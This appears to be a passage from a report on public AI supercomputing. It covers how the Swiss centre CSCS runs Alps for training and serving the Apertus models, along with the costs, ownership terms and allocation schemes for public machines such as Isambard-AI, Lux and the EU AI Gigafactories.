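A researcher logs in to a shared entry server and writes a job script, a short file that lists the number of nodes (servers) the job needs, how long it needs them, and the program to run. The researcher submits the script to a scheduling program, usually Slurm, which places the job in a queue. When enough nodes are free, Slurm starts the job and gives it sole use of them. When the requested time runs out, Slurm stops the job, even if it is unfinished, and gives the nodes to the next job.

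The queue keeps an expensive machine busy because another job is nearly always waiting, but it also delays users' work. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait at anything from minutes to days.

Each stage of a model's life strains the system differently. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, far longer than a normal time limit, and one faulty node can stop the whole job. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular use with a smaller set of examples. Each run may need only a few GPUs for an hour, but researchers use the result of one run to plan the next, so twenty runs that each wait a day in the queue take nearly three weeks.

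Inference has no natural end, so a time limit makes no sense for it. Some users keep a chatbot running with jobs that resubmit themselves to the queue, which *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) calls a brittle solution. AI teams also want small programs that run all the time, such as databases and experiment trackers. An ordinary server could host these, but if the centre offers none, people put them on GPU nodes.

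### Splitting one machine into several

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a node. CSCS uses software to divide them into "vClusters", each with its own services for one community, such as weather forecasters or AI researchers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers. The lowest starts the nodes and sorts them into groups, the middle installs the services each group needs, and the top provides what users see, such as Slurm. Staff still move nodes between communities by hand, changing each node's label in the lowest layer and reconfiguring it.

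The main AI cluster, Clariden, had about 1,500 nodes when CSCS trained its first large language model. A second cluster, Bristen, used older GPUs to prepare data and test models, which left the newer chips free for training. This arrangement gives CSCS, within a single machine, some of the separation that Oak Ridge gets from using two, and CSCS can change how the machine is divided when demand changes. Engineers could also test fixes on the AI nodes without disrupting the weather service.

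Traditional centres maintain one set of software for everybody, but AI researchers change their tools too often for that. CSCS instead lets them bring containers, which are files that pack a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. Many AI users start from a ready-made container that Nvidia publishes. When the job starts, the system inserts Alps's own GPU and network software, because a generic container could not use the fast network properly. Nobody can test every combination of versions that users might bring, so CSCS monitors a few popular ones.

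Many centres also offer notebooks, web pages on which a user runs a program piece by piece. Garcia Lopez and colleagues point out that on a supercomputer a notebook usually runs as an ordinary Slurm job, which waits in the queue and then holds a fixed number of GPUs even while the user is thinking. CSCS has a web interface, FirecREST, that lets other programs submit and follow Slurm jobs. The centre plans to use it for simple fine-tuning, so that a small company could choose a model, upload its data and start a prepared job without writing a script. This service is still exploratory.

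### What it took to train Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and CSCS developed the Apertus language models together. Preparation began in 2024, and pre-training ran from March to early August 2025. The first version came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages.

A common rule of thumb gives the work involved in training:

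total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For the larger model this is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24. The table's total for the smaller model comes from the rule of thumb, and its GPU-hours come from the model's typical speed.

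| | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Total FLOP | about 7 × 10^23 | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | about 7,000 | 723 on 4,096 GPUs |
| GPU-hours | about 600,000 | about 6 million |

The 70B run began on 2,048 GPUs and later doubled to 4,096, or 38 per cent of Alps. At that size, each GPU ran at about 80 per cent of its speed in a 32-GPU test, and the job processed 3 million tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, so roughly a third of the time would go to interruptions and other overheads. Their figure of 6 million GPU-hours excludes failures, downtime and the slow early runs.

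By the same figures, each GPU performed about 325 teraFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, about a third of its peak of about 1 petaFLOP/s in that format. This utilisation is a little below the 40 per cent assumed earlier for Lux and Isambard-AI, and it excludes time when the job was down.

Six million GPU-hours is about 6 per cent of what Alps can supply in a year, so a national machine of this size can train a 70B model without giving up its other work. It is harder to hold more than a third of the machine at once for months. A model that needed ten times the FLOP would use nearly two thirds of a year's supply, even without overheads. Colossus 2, the largest private site in the first section's table, could provide 6 million GPU-hours in about four hours.

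The result is a useful open model that lags behind the leading ones. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models, which publish their data and code as well as their weights, still trail those that publish only weights. They improved Apertus by continuing its training instead of starting again, using 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B, and added image and audio understanding. By the rule of thumb, the larger model's extra training took about an eighth as much compute as its original training. A public centre can fit in regular upgrades of this kind much more easily than a new model each time.

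### Failures and fixes

Early production runs on 2,048 GPUs restarted often and varied widely in speed. Coles and colleagues traced most of these problems to the layers between the hardware and the training program.

Storage was one of the main causes. Thousands of processes read the 63 terabytes of training data from a disk system shared with the rest of Alps. Preparing the data had already slowed other users' jobs, and competing jobs then slowed the training. CSCS moved the data to flash storage, which handles many small reads at once, and kept the model's saved copies on hard disks, which handle large continuous writes well. The problem returned with the 8B model because smaller models process data faster, so a centre has to size its storage for the jobs that read data fastest as well as for the largest ones.

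Several faults lay in the system software:

- A feature of Nvidia's driver that moved data between CPU and GPU memory flooded some processor cores with interruptions. CSCS switched it off until Nvidia had corrected it.
- A bug in Linux crashed nodes during long runs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. Engineers worked around it by altering the Nvidia driver.
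- Linux left copies of recently used files in GPU memory, so that training ran out of space. CSCS began clearing them before each job and admitted a node only if at least 90 per cent of its GPU memory was free.
- Urgent control messages got stuck behind bulk data on the network. The engineers moved them to a separate traffic class, and the makers of the network software adopted the change.

Some faults can go unnoticed for years because they rarely affect small jobs. One occurred in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and a program scores them. Two processes on the same node sometimes picked the same network port, which made the job fail. The chance of this was about 0.6 per cent on a small job. If each node carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one collision on 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or about 79 per cent, close to the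 78 per cent that Coles and colleagues report. A centre that tested a handful of nodes before buying a machine would almost certainly miss a fault like this.

The team also tried switching the 8B model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens of training. Training ran 26 per cent faster, although the chip's peak speed is twice as high at FP8 as at 16 bits. After another 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, so the team restored an earlier copy and returned to 16 bits. Members of the group have since found a model design that trains more stably at FP8. Still, a centre that compares machines by FP8 speed should ask whether its users can train in that format yet.

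The problems also included a storm that interrupted the cooling system, which draws water from Lake Lugano, and competition from other projects for the machine. Researchers also used Alps to check which websites had opted out of AI training. The traffic looked like an attack, and internet providers raised alarms. CSCS's addresses could have been blocked, which would have cut off scientists in every field, and CSCS now forbids web crawling from Alps.

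### Checkpoints and failing nodes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and its training state. After a crash, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Frequent saving wastes time on writing, and infrequent saving wastes time on repeated work. The Young–Daly formula estimates the best compromise:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

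Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the time to save at a few seconds and the time between failures at a few hours. If saving takes 10 seconds and failures come five hours apart, for example, the formula gives an interval of 10 minutes. The team's exact inputs were probably different, and it saved every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. A crash therefore destroyed 12 minutes of work on average, or about 800 GPU-hours. The exact interval makes fairly little difference. With the example's inputs, saving and redoing lost work would take up 4.6 per cent of the time at 24-minute intervals and 3.3 per cent at 10-minute intervals.

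Checkpoints also let a run of several months fit into a batch system. CSCS raised the time limit to 48 hours, so a 90-day run needs at least 45 jobs in a row. Each job queued the next one, and Slurm ran only one of them at a time. A few minutes before the limit, Slurm sent the job a signal to save its work and stop. CSCS also reserved part of the machine for these jobs, with spare nodes to replace any that broke.

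A slow node can do as much damage as a broken one. In this kind of training the GPUs exchange results at every step, so thousands of them wait for the slowest. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes quick tests, run just before a large job, that check things such as each GPU's temperature, free memory and network speed. If a node fails a test, the job leaves it out or gives up the whole allocation before wasting time on it. Staff can collect the results and repair nodes that fail repeatedly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues presented this system as part of the platform in 2025, but Coles and colleagues described it in April 2026 as still in development.

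### Keeping a model online

CSCS has added Kubernetes, the standard tool for running programs in commercial clouds, for services that must not stop. A user specifies what should be running, such as two copies of a model behind a web address, and Kubernetes starts a new copy if one fails. The CSCS version, nicknamed Alpernetes, runs its control software and light services on ordinary servers and uses about a dozen Alps nodes for work that needs GPUs. Research groups can set up their own services or send requests to models that CSCS runs for them.

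Conciatore and colleagues report that the Kubernetes cluster had no unplanned downtime between September 2025 and the writing of their paper in spring 2026. However, work that needs Alps's GPUs has to wait when Alps itself closes for maintenance.

They also timed a small training job, an image classifier on two nodes, under both schedulers. It took 81 seconds under Slurm and 1,165 under Kubernetes, about 14 times as long. Kubernetes could not yet use the network's fastest mode, and communication takes up an unusually large share of the training time for such a small model, so the gap would be narrower for most real jobs. CSCS has sensibly kept large-scale training on Slurm.

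The drawback of a permanent service is that it holds GPUs whether or not anyone is using them. Over two days in March 2026, the Swiss service produced about 1 million tokens with Apertus 70B, at an average of one every 42 milliseconds for each request. Handling the requests one after another would have taken 42,000 seconds, or 11.7 hours. Suppose that the model had one node of four GPUs to itself:

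- GPU-hours held: 4 × 48 = 192
- GPU-hours in use: 4 × 11.7 = 47
- GPU-hours idle: 192 − 47 = 145, or 76 per cent

The true idle share would be higher, since the software can answer several requests at once. Over a year, this node would lose about 26,500 GPU-hours. If all twelve nodes stood idle as often, the loss would be about 320,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what it took to train the 8B model but only a third of 1 per cent of Alps's yearly supply. A centre can accept that loss on a dozen nodes, but leaving several hundred idle as often would be a serious waste.

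CSCS would like to keep a small permanent pool of nodes and borrow more from Slurm at busy times. It has not yet worked out when to move nodes, how to move them quickly and reliably, or how to avoid disrupting jobs on either side. Large models also take time to load. Shared storage is also unresolved, because data a user has prepared under Slurm are not automatically available under Kubernetes.

### Do AI Factories need cloud software?

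Garcia Lopez and colleagues argue that Europe's AI Factories will fail to attract AI companies if they offer only supercomputer software. AI developers already use Kubernetes, and expecting them to learn Slurm and parallel programming is unrealistic. A batch job also cannot grow when demand rises. Training is only part of the work, and they cite a study of Google's systems in which analysing and checking data and models took more computing than training.

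They compare three designs. A centre can let users reach its existing system through a simple web page, which costs little, but jobs still wait in the queue. It can build a separate cloud cluster beside the supercomputer, but then neither system can use the other's idle GPUs. They recommend the third design, which runs both batch and cloud software on one machine, with shared data and schedulers that can transfer nodes between them.

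Conciatore and colleagues reply, in effect, that centres can adapt. They regard the conflict between batch jobs and permanent services as mainly an engineering problem, and they have kept Slurm while adding Kubernetes for the work that Slurm handles badly. But their setup so far is closer to the separate cluster than to the shared machine, because it runs on dedicated nodes, which they concede fragments the system.

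The two camps hold fairly similar views, and Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich co-wrote both *AI Factories* and the 2025 Swiss paper on services. *AI Factories* accepts that most European centres lack the money and skills to become public cloud providers, and it would leave public-facing inference to outside clouds. The Swiss paper says that CSCS cannot promise strict service levels and that the centre's main task is large-scale science. It values Kubernetes partly because a team can use it to move a finished service to a commercial provider. Both groups have a stake in their conclusions. *AI Factories* has co-authors from IBM and OpenNebula, whose software it recommends, and the Swiss engineers are assessing their own work.

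How much inference a supercomputer should host is still disputed. Apertus shows that a centre can adapt to pre-training, given enough skilled engineers and help from its suppliers. The evidence on inference is much thinner. It comes from a dozen nodes and includes no systematic performance tests. Conciatore and colleagues acknowledge that small inference jobs may run more efficiently on an ordinary cloud. A centre with few staff would do better to start with containers, quick fine-tuning and short-lived test services. Permanent inference services make most sense where the data are too large or too sensitive to move off site.

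### Signs of a badly run service

Several warning signs appear in the job records or in users' habits before anyone complains:

- **Users keep their own lists of bad nodes.** Slurm lets a job exclude particular nodes. If several teams do this, the centre is not finding and repairing faults fast enough.
- **The same job runs at different speeds on different days.** The cause is often storage or the network. Staff can spot the change by tracking tokens per second or a similar measure of progress.
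- **Large jobs fail before their first checkpoint.** They use up GPU-hours and leave nothing behind.
- **GPU nodes host websites and databases.** Users have nowhere else to put them.
- **Short jobs wait longer than they run.** People who are fine-tuning models suffer most from this.
- **Nobody knows which files to delete.** Each checkpoint of a 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a team trying many versions can fill petabytes. If the centre has kept no record of what each file is for, it cannot safely clear space when the storage runs out.

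## Paying for the machine and dividing its hours with companies

A government can buy an AI supercomputer outright, share the cost with a company, or pay for hours on a machine that a company owns. It usually controls fewer hours if it spends less on the machine. The contract settles who runs the machine, who may buy time on it and whose jobs run first.

| Model | Example | Who pays for the machine | Who decides how to use the hours |
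|---|---|---|---|
| Full public purchase | Isambard-AI | the British government | the government |
| Co-investment | Lux | DOE and AMD | DOE for half, AMD and paying partners for half |
| Purchase of hours | EU Gigafactories | a company-led consortium | public buyers for their hours, the consortium for the rest |
| Private finance on a public site | Argonne's planned centre | mainly private investors | not yet settled |

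### Buying the whole machine

The British government paid for Isambard-AI, with Nvidia and HPE as suppliers rather than investors, so it decides how to use all 5,448 GPUs. It can give hours to a start-up, move them to an urgent project or refuse a job without asking an investor. It also bears the whole loss when GPUs stand idle.

Several public bodies can share the cost of an AI supercomputer. The High-Performance Computing Center in Stuttgart is getting HammerHAI, an AI machine priced at €55 million (about $65 million), according to its supplier, HPE. EuroHPC, the German research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg are paying for it, and none of them has to sell computing hours to recover the money. Public budgets can cover a machine at that price, but the largest American plan, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, needs more than 90 times as much for its first phase alone.

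### Lux: half the hours for AMD and its partners

AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux, but neither partner has published the amount. DOE has mentioned only "more than $1 billion in public-private investment" at Oak Ridge, a figure that also covers the much larger Discovery. Zhang reports that the laboratories' spokespeople would not say how much each side was contributing. Outsiders cannot judge whether half of Lux's hours is a fair return on AMD's money.

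The Genesis Mission gets half of Lux's 3.5 million yearly node-hours, and OLCF reserves the other half for paid access by public and private partners. AMD will use some of those hours to develop and test its own products, and will offer some to other organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), Oak Ridge announced in November that the hours Genesis does not receive will be available to AMD. OLCF does not say how many hours AMD may keep.

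Paying partners must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours per six months:

- Paid half of the machine: 3.5 million ÷ 2 = 1.75 million node-hours a year
- Minimum purchase as a share of it: 175,000 ÷ 1.75 million = 10 per cent
- Minimum purchase in GPU-hours: 175,000 × 8 = 1.4 million

The paid half therefore has room for ten minimum purchases a year, or five partners at a time, and fewer once AMD has taken its own hours. Buyers pay DOE's standard rate for proprietary work. If that rate were close to Isambard-AI's cost at full use, about £1.15 per GPU-hour, the minimum purchase would cost £1.6 million, which few university groups or young companies could afford. The terms suit an established firm or public agency that needs about 40 nodes around the clock for six months, or 400 nodes for 18 days. A paid project can start in any month and last up to five years.

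Partners may run jobs of any size, up to nearly the full machine. The 30-day training run from the first section would take 360,000 node-hours, or just over two minimum purchases. At the same speed, the paid half could supply about 10^26 FLOP a year. A company could therefore do a large commercial training run on a government machine. Splitting the yearly hours does not determine whose jobs run first, and Genesis projects would have to wait during such a run.

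DOE keeps one important form of control because OLCF operates Lux on its behalf. Staff at the government-owned laboratory run the scheduler and keep the accounts for both halves, so they can see which partner is running a large job, even though DOE did not choose the project.

### Equinox and Solstice: a partnership without published terms

DOE announced two machines for Argonne in the same week of October 2025 as the Lux agreement. According to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice will have 100,000. Nvidia expects the pair to deliver 2,200 exaFLOP/s of "AI performance", according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. That is 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, more than four times the dense FP8 peak of a B200, so the figure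 probably assumes FP4 and sparsity. At dense FP8, the two machines together would reach about 500 exaFLOP/s, which is 25 times the speed of Lux but about a quarter of the capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still lists both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". This is despite Equinox being due to go into an existing laboratory building. Solstice has never had a public completion date.

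In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build, finance and use a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. The centre would have computing power on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia, the "anchor partner", would supply the chips. It matches Solstice in size, site and chip supplier, and is probably the same project in a new form. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects most of the money to come from outside the federal government, including at least $6 billion in the first 18 months.

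Investors will want that money back. If $6 billion bought all 100,000 GPUs and they ran without a break for five years, the calculation would be:

- GPU-hours: 100,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 4.38 billion
- Investment per GPU-hour: $6 billion ÷ 4.38 billion = $1.37
- Investment per paid GPU-hour, if researchers used half the machine free of charge: $2.74

Electricity, staff and profit would be extra. Every free hour for science raises the price the other customers must pay, so the investors have a reason to keep the public share small.

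Argonne's request invited organisations to use, co-fund or reserve capacity on such a machine, so private use is part of the plan, but DOE and its partners have not published a split of hours like the one for Lux. Ownership is also unclear. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who publishes notes on these systems, writes that nobody outside the project knows who is paying for Solstice, where it will stand or what research it is for. He thinks Equinox may be a "dedicated region", a part of Oracle's cloud installed inside the laboratory's building. If so, Argonne could become the customer of a company that runs a machine on Argonne's premises. Lockwood's notes are sometimes wrong on details (they give Lux 10,000 GPUs, more than twice the real number), but the official announcements do not settle these points. ITPro asked Oracle for technical details of its part and received none.

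The order of events is also open to criticism, because DOE named Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025, nine months before Argonne asked the wider market about business models. Argonne says it is open to more partners, but with Nvidia already in place as the chip supplier, rival bids can do little to test the price of the chips, the most expensive component.

Lockwood makes a similar complaint about Genesis research grants. Applicants for a $293 million round in March 2026 effectively had to bring in a company, and the company had to sign a binding letter of commitment. Earlier programmes asked only for non-binding letters of support. DOE also advertised for reviewers, which he takes as a sign that most of the usual reviewers were applying for the money themselves.

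Lockwood also argues that much of the Genesis money is existing funding under a new name. As he understands it, DOE took the $293 million from the research budgets of its own offices and then invited them to compete for it. A $320 million package in December 2025 included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific software programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment, both of which are older than Genesis. Relabelling does not in itself take money away from a project. But if Lockwood is right about the 2026 round, some groups that once had secure funding now have to find a corporate partner to win it back.

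### Europe's Gigafactories: paying for a share of the hours

The EU has published far more about its terms. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the Union to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a Gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more participating states must at least match this, and the consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. Together, the EU and the states can pay about a third of the equipment cost. The equipment includes processors, storage, networks, racks and their cooling, but not the building.

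The regulation allows public funders to receive their share of computing time in two ways. They can pay for part of the equipment in advance and own it for at least five years. If the consortium then takes over the equipment, its remaining value is converted into further computing time. Alternatively, they can promise to buy hours for at least five years without owning any of the equipment. In both cases, each funder's computing time is proportional to what it pays.

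EuroHPC's joint undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs the procurement, at first planned to let each consortium choose between the two. The final terms, in its *Tender Specifications* (2026), offer only the purchase of hours. Payments begin when the site passes a technical audit and continue for five years, so the public does not lose its money if a consortium fails to finish. But the consortium must first finance the whole site, which is estimated to cost at least €4–5 billion.

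The call has two lots. All accelerator numbers are minimums in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerators in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Accelerators in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money per project in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Suppose a large project spends €1.2 billion on computing equipment in phase 1. The 17 per cent limit is €204 million, so the project can receive the full €200 million from the EU, and the states add another €200 million. Its 40,000 accelerators can supply 1.75 billion GPU-hours over five years (40,000 × 8,760 × 5). The table compares two ways of turning the public €400 million into hours. The first gives the funders a share of the hours equal to their share of the equipment cost. The second assumes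 they buy hours at €2 each.

| | Share of equipment cost | Purchase at €2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Public payment | €400 million | €400 million |
| GPU-hours over five years | 584 million | 200 million |
| Share of the site | 33% | 11% |
| Same as running non-stop | 13,300 GPUs | 4,600 GPUs |

The difference arises because the price of an hour also has to cover electricity, staff, the building, user support and profit. €400 million would buy a third of the site's hours only if the price were €0.68 per GPU-hour, far below the cost of running Isambard-AI. Paying a third of the equipment cost is therefore unlikely to secure a third of the hours. The actual share will depend on the price each consortium bids. The tender does reward low bids, and it calls for large discounts because the public is committing for five years.

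Only part of the purchased time is for building models. Ready-made services, such as access to finished models, take up 40 per cent of the initial public hours in the large projects and half in the medium ones. At €2 per GPU-hour, the example leaves 24 million GPU-hours a year for development. Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million, so this would be enough for four such models a year. But a training run of that size also needs thousands of GPUs at once. The consortium must give priority to very large public jobs, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and in agreement with the public buyers. A public project could have enough hours for a large model and still wait a long time for a block of GPUs big enough to train it.

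### Late deadlines and missing money

All EU governments voted for the regulation in January 2026, but ten attached a statement of concern: Austria, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. In the statement, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), they support the Gigafactories but object to the process. The Commission expected binding financial promises within weeks but had not yet shown governments drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement. The ten wanted time to check that the sites they paid for would meet their technical and security needs and offer their preferred financing terms.

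They had good reason to worry about the terms, because no state can choose on its own which consortium it will pay. Independent experts help assess the bids, and EuroHPC JU keeps governments out of the evaluation to make the contest fair. Governments vote on the final choice in EuroHPC's governing board, where the regulation gives EU member states half of the votes, but the others can outvote a single country. A country that has made a commitment must pay its share if any consortium with a site there wins. Governments with little money to spare start at a disadvantage. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies* (2026) notes that large infrastructure schemes tend to favour the richest member states.

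Eighteen states had signed the procurement agreement when the call opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU first moved the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it extended the deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders also had to re-enter their applications through a new link. The deadline for large projects has since moved to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. Spain is competing in that group through a consortium that includes its national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

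The delays have annoyed some bidders. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the bid by the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional, and that Europe needed investment instead of more paperwork. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so those that sign in the first half of 2027 might not start until the second half of 2028.

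Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has €1 billion available for phase 1. The other €4 billion depends on a successor to EuroHPC JU and on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. The contracts commit the EU only to phase 1, but bidders must submit a binding plan for phase 2. If the later money does not arrive, a medium-sized Gigafactory could remain at 25,000 accelerators, hardly more than JUPITER has today.

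### Is sharing worth it?

How quickly a machine opens probably depends more on having a ready site and a supplier with chips in stock than on who pays. Supporters of sharing machines with companies point first to speed. Lux opened about a year after DOE and AMD agreed to build it, while Discovery, announced on the same day, will not arrive until 2028. But Oak Ridge put Lux into an existing computing centre, and had first hoped to install it in early 2026. Isambard-AI took 21 months with public money alone, even though Bristol had to build a data centre for it. Equinox has a company partnership and an existing building, yet has missed its planned date.

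The argument from cost is stronger. Senate appropriators offered at most about $468 million for the whole of Genesis in 2027, less than a tenth of what Argonne needs for its first phase, so DOE cannot buy a machine of that size from this budget. Europe has the same problem on a larger scale. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026) compares the total planned for the Gigafactories, most of it private, with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026 alone. Without private money, governments would have to build a much smaller machine or none.

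Partners can also provide newer chips. AMD, for example, had its own reasons to put its latest product into a famous laboratory. The EU's scoring favours current processors, and the price per unit of performance may not rise in phase 2. However, a chip maker that co-invests will supply its own chips, so the laboratory loses much of its freedom to choose. A public buyer that agrees a five-year price may also overpay if the market falls.

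In these partnerships, the public mainly gives up sites and electricity, which investment figures seldom include. A laboratory that commits land and grid capacity to a partner cannot use them for anything else. Argonne's partnership also benefits from a political push for quick approval. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* links it to President Trump's order on faster federal permits for data centres. In the European example at €2 per hour, nearly nine tenths of the site's computing time and about the same share of its electricity would serve the consortium's other customers. A large Gigafactory must eventually support 150 megawatts of computing, about 30 times what Bristol had for Isambard-AI. People who live near such a site may reasonably ask why a mostly commercial data centre received public support and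 a place on the grid.

Some of those customers may be the large American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The tender lets them rent capacity as "anchor customers" and run it largely by their own rules. EAIF (2026), an AI industry group, called it inconsistent to give such companies publicly funded capacity and asked that European start-ups, smaller firms and researchers get priority. Anchor customers make a site easier to finance, and the hours public funders buy remain separate. But the public commitment lowers the risk for the whole site, which indirectly helps every customer.

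Sharing a machine with companies also limits how much of it a government can use in an emergency. Britain could use all of Isambard-AI to respond to a disease outbreak or test a dangerous AI model, but DOE can be sure of only half of Lux's hours, and European governments may control a ninth of a Gigafactory. Sharing is therefore less risky for extra capacity beside a machine the government fully controls, as with Lux and Frontier at Oak Ridge, than for a country's only large AI machine.

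### Contract terms that show who is in control

Press releases usually give the number of GPUs and the total investment, which say little about control. The following terms are more informative:

- Who operates the machine? At Lux it is a public laboratory. At a Gigafactory it is the consortium, through companies or public bodies that must be based in the EU.
- What is the public share a share of? Lux's 504 or so nodes could supply 4.4 million node-hours a year if they never stopped, but the partners divide only 3.5 million. The contract should say whose half shrinks if the machine breaks down more often than planned.
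- Who gets the full machine when both sides want it? "Best efforts" is a weak promise. A fixed number of days a year for large public jobs would be stronger.
- Can the company resell its hours, and can the public side refuse a buyer? In Europe, user screening covers the entire site, including capacity that a cloud company resells.
- What may the public side see? A Gigafactory must send EuroHPC's governing board a yearly audit report on the use of the EU's hours. It has no matching duty to report every commercial job, though a public body monitors what types of users have access.
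- Who can approve a new owner or purpose? For a Gigafactory, a body made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site must agree first. The states' votes on its affairs depend on how much each has committed.
- Does the supplier also sit on the buyer's side? The EU regulation requires extra safeguards against conflicts of interest when a consortium includes a technology supplier.
- Who owns the equipment at the end? A buyer of hours has nothing left when the contract expires, while an owner can keep the machine running or exchange its value for more time.

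A missing answer is a warning sign, especially when a partner has already begun to invest. Argonne can still settle all these points before it signs with investors for its large centre. It will have much less bargaining power once they have paid for the first GPUs.

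## Allocating hours among researchers and firms

Once the contracts have fixed the public share of a machine, someone has to decide who may use that share. Most public programmes give the time away, so applicants ask for much more than is available. Each way of choosing among applicants favours a different kind of user.

### Five ways to choose users

National centres have traditionally relied on expert peer review. Outside specialists judge and rank proposals on scientific merit, while staff check that each program can use the machine well. This suits very large awards, where a mistake can waste millions of GPU-hours. But specialists are scarce, and groups with long publication records convince them more easily than newcomers do. Peer review is also slow. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026) gives a review time of four months for simulation projects, or six for the largest.

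In distributed peer review, applicants score one another's proposals. The supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications, so the funder does not need to recruit a panel. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main research funder, uses this method for its AI supercomputers. UKRI (2026) reports positive results at the European Southern Observatory and the Volkswagen Foundation, and expects quicker and more consistent reviews. However, applicants may know little about a rival's field, and a start-up has to show its plans to potential competitors.

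A partial lottery addresses a different problem, which is that review scores are less precise than they look. If five reviewers each give a proposal one to five stars, one reviewer who is a star harsher lowers the average by 0.2. In a strict ranking, a gap that small can decide who gets a million GPU-hours. In a partial lottery, the funder sorts proposals into broad groups and draws lots among those of similar quality. This helps newcomers because reputation counts for less near the cut-off. However, a slightly better project sometimes loses to a slightly worse one.

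First come, first served is the quickest way to allocate hours. Staff check only that the applicant is eligible and that the job will run. This works for small awards, because a poor project wastes few hours. For large awards, it would favour whoever heard about the call first.

Governments can also select projects by national priority, such as fusion research or home-grown AI companies. This lets them concentrate hours on a few large efforts, but good work in other fields loses out. It can also favour groups that are ready to apply quickly. The British call *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) offered university and public-sector groups time on Isambard-AI for work in four areas, including defence. It opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later, so a group without a project already in mind had little chance. According to the call, applicants answered 17 questions and an independent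 panel of AI researchers rapidly judged the applications.

### Britain's open access call, step by step

In summer 2026 UKRI offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI in a call that combined three of these methods. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A university, company or public body proposes a project and asks for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over 6 or 12 months. The project must fit one of six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research or quantum technology.
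2. UKRI checks that the applicant is eligible and that the proposal fits the call.
3. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline.
4. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers.
5. Top-tier projects receive hours first, with a lottery if there are too few for all of them. A lottery then decides which middle-tier projects share what is left. The bottom tier gets nothing.
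6. UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) make the final decision. They also keep the right to pause projects for urgent national work.

Reviewers have three to four weeks and should write at least 250 words on each proposal, according to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026). They may not use generative AI, because the proposals are confidential. Applicants who give consistently poor or unsupported scores lose their own place in the competition.

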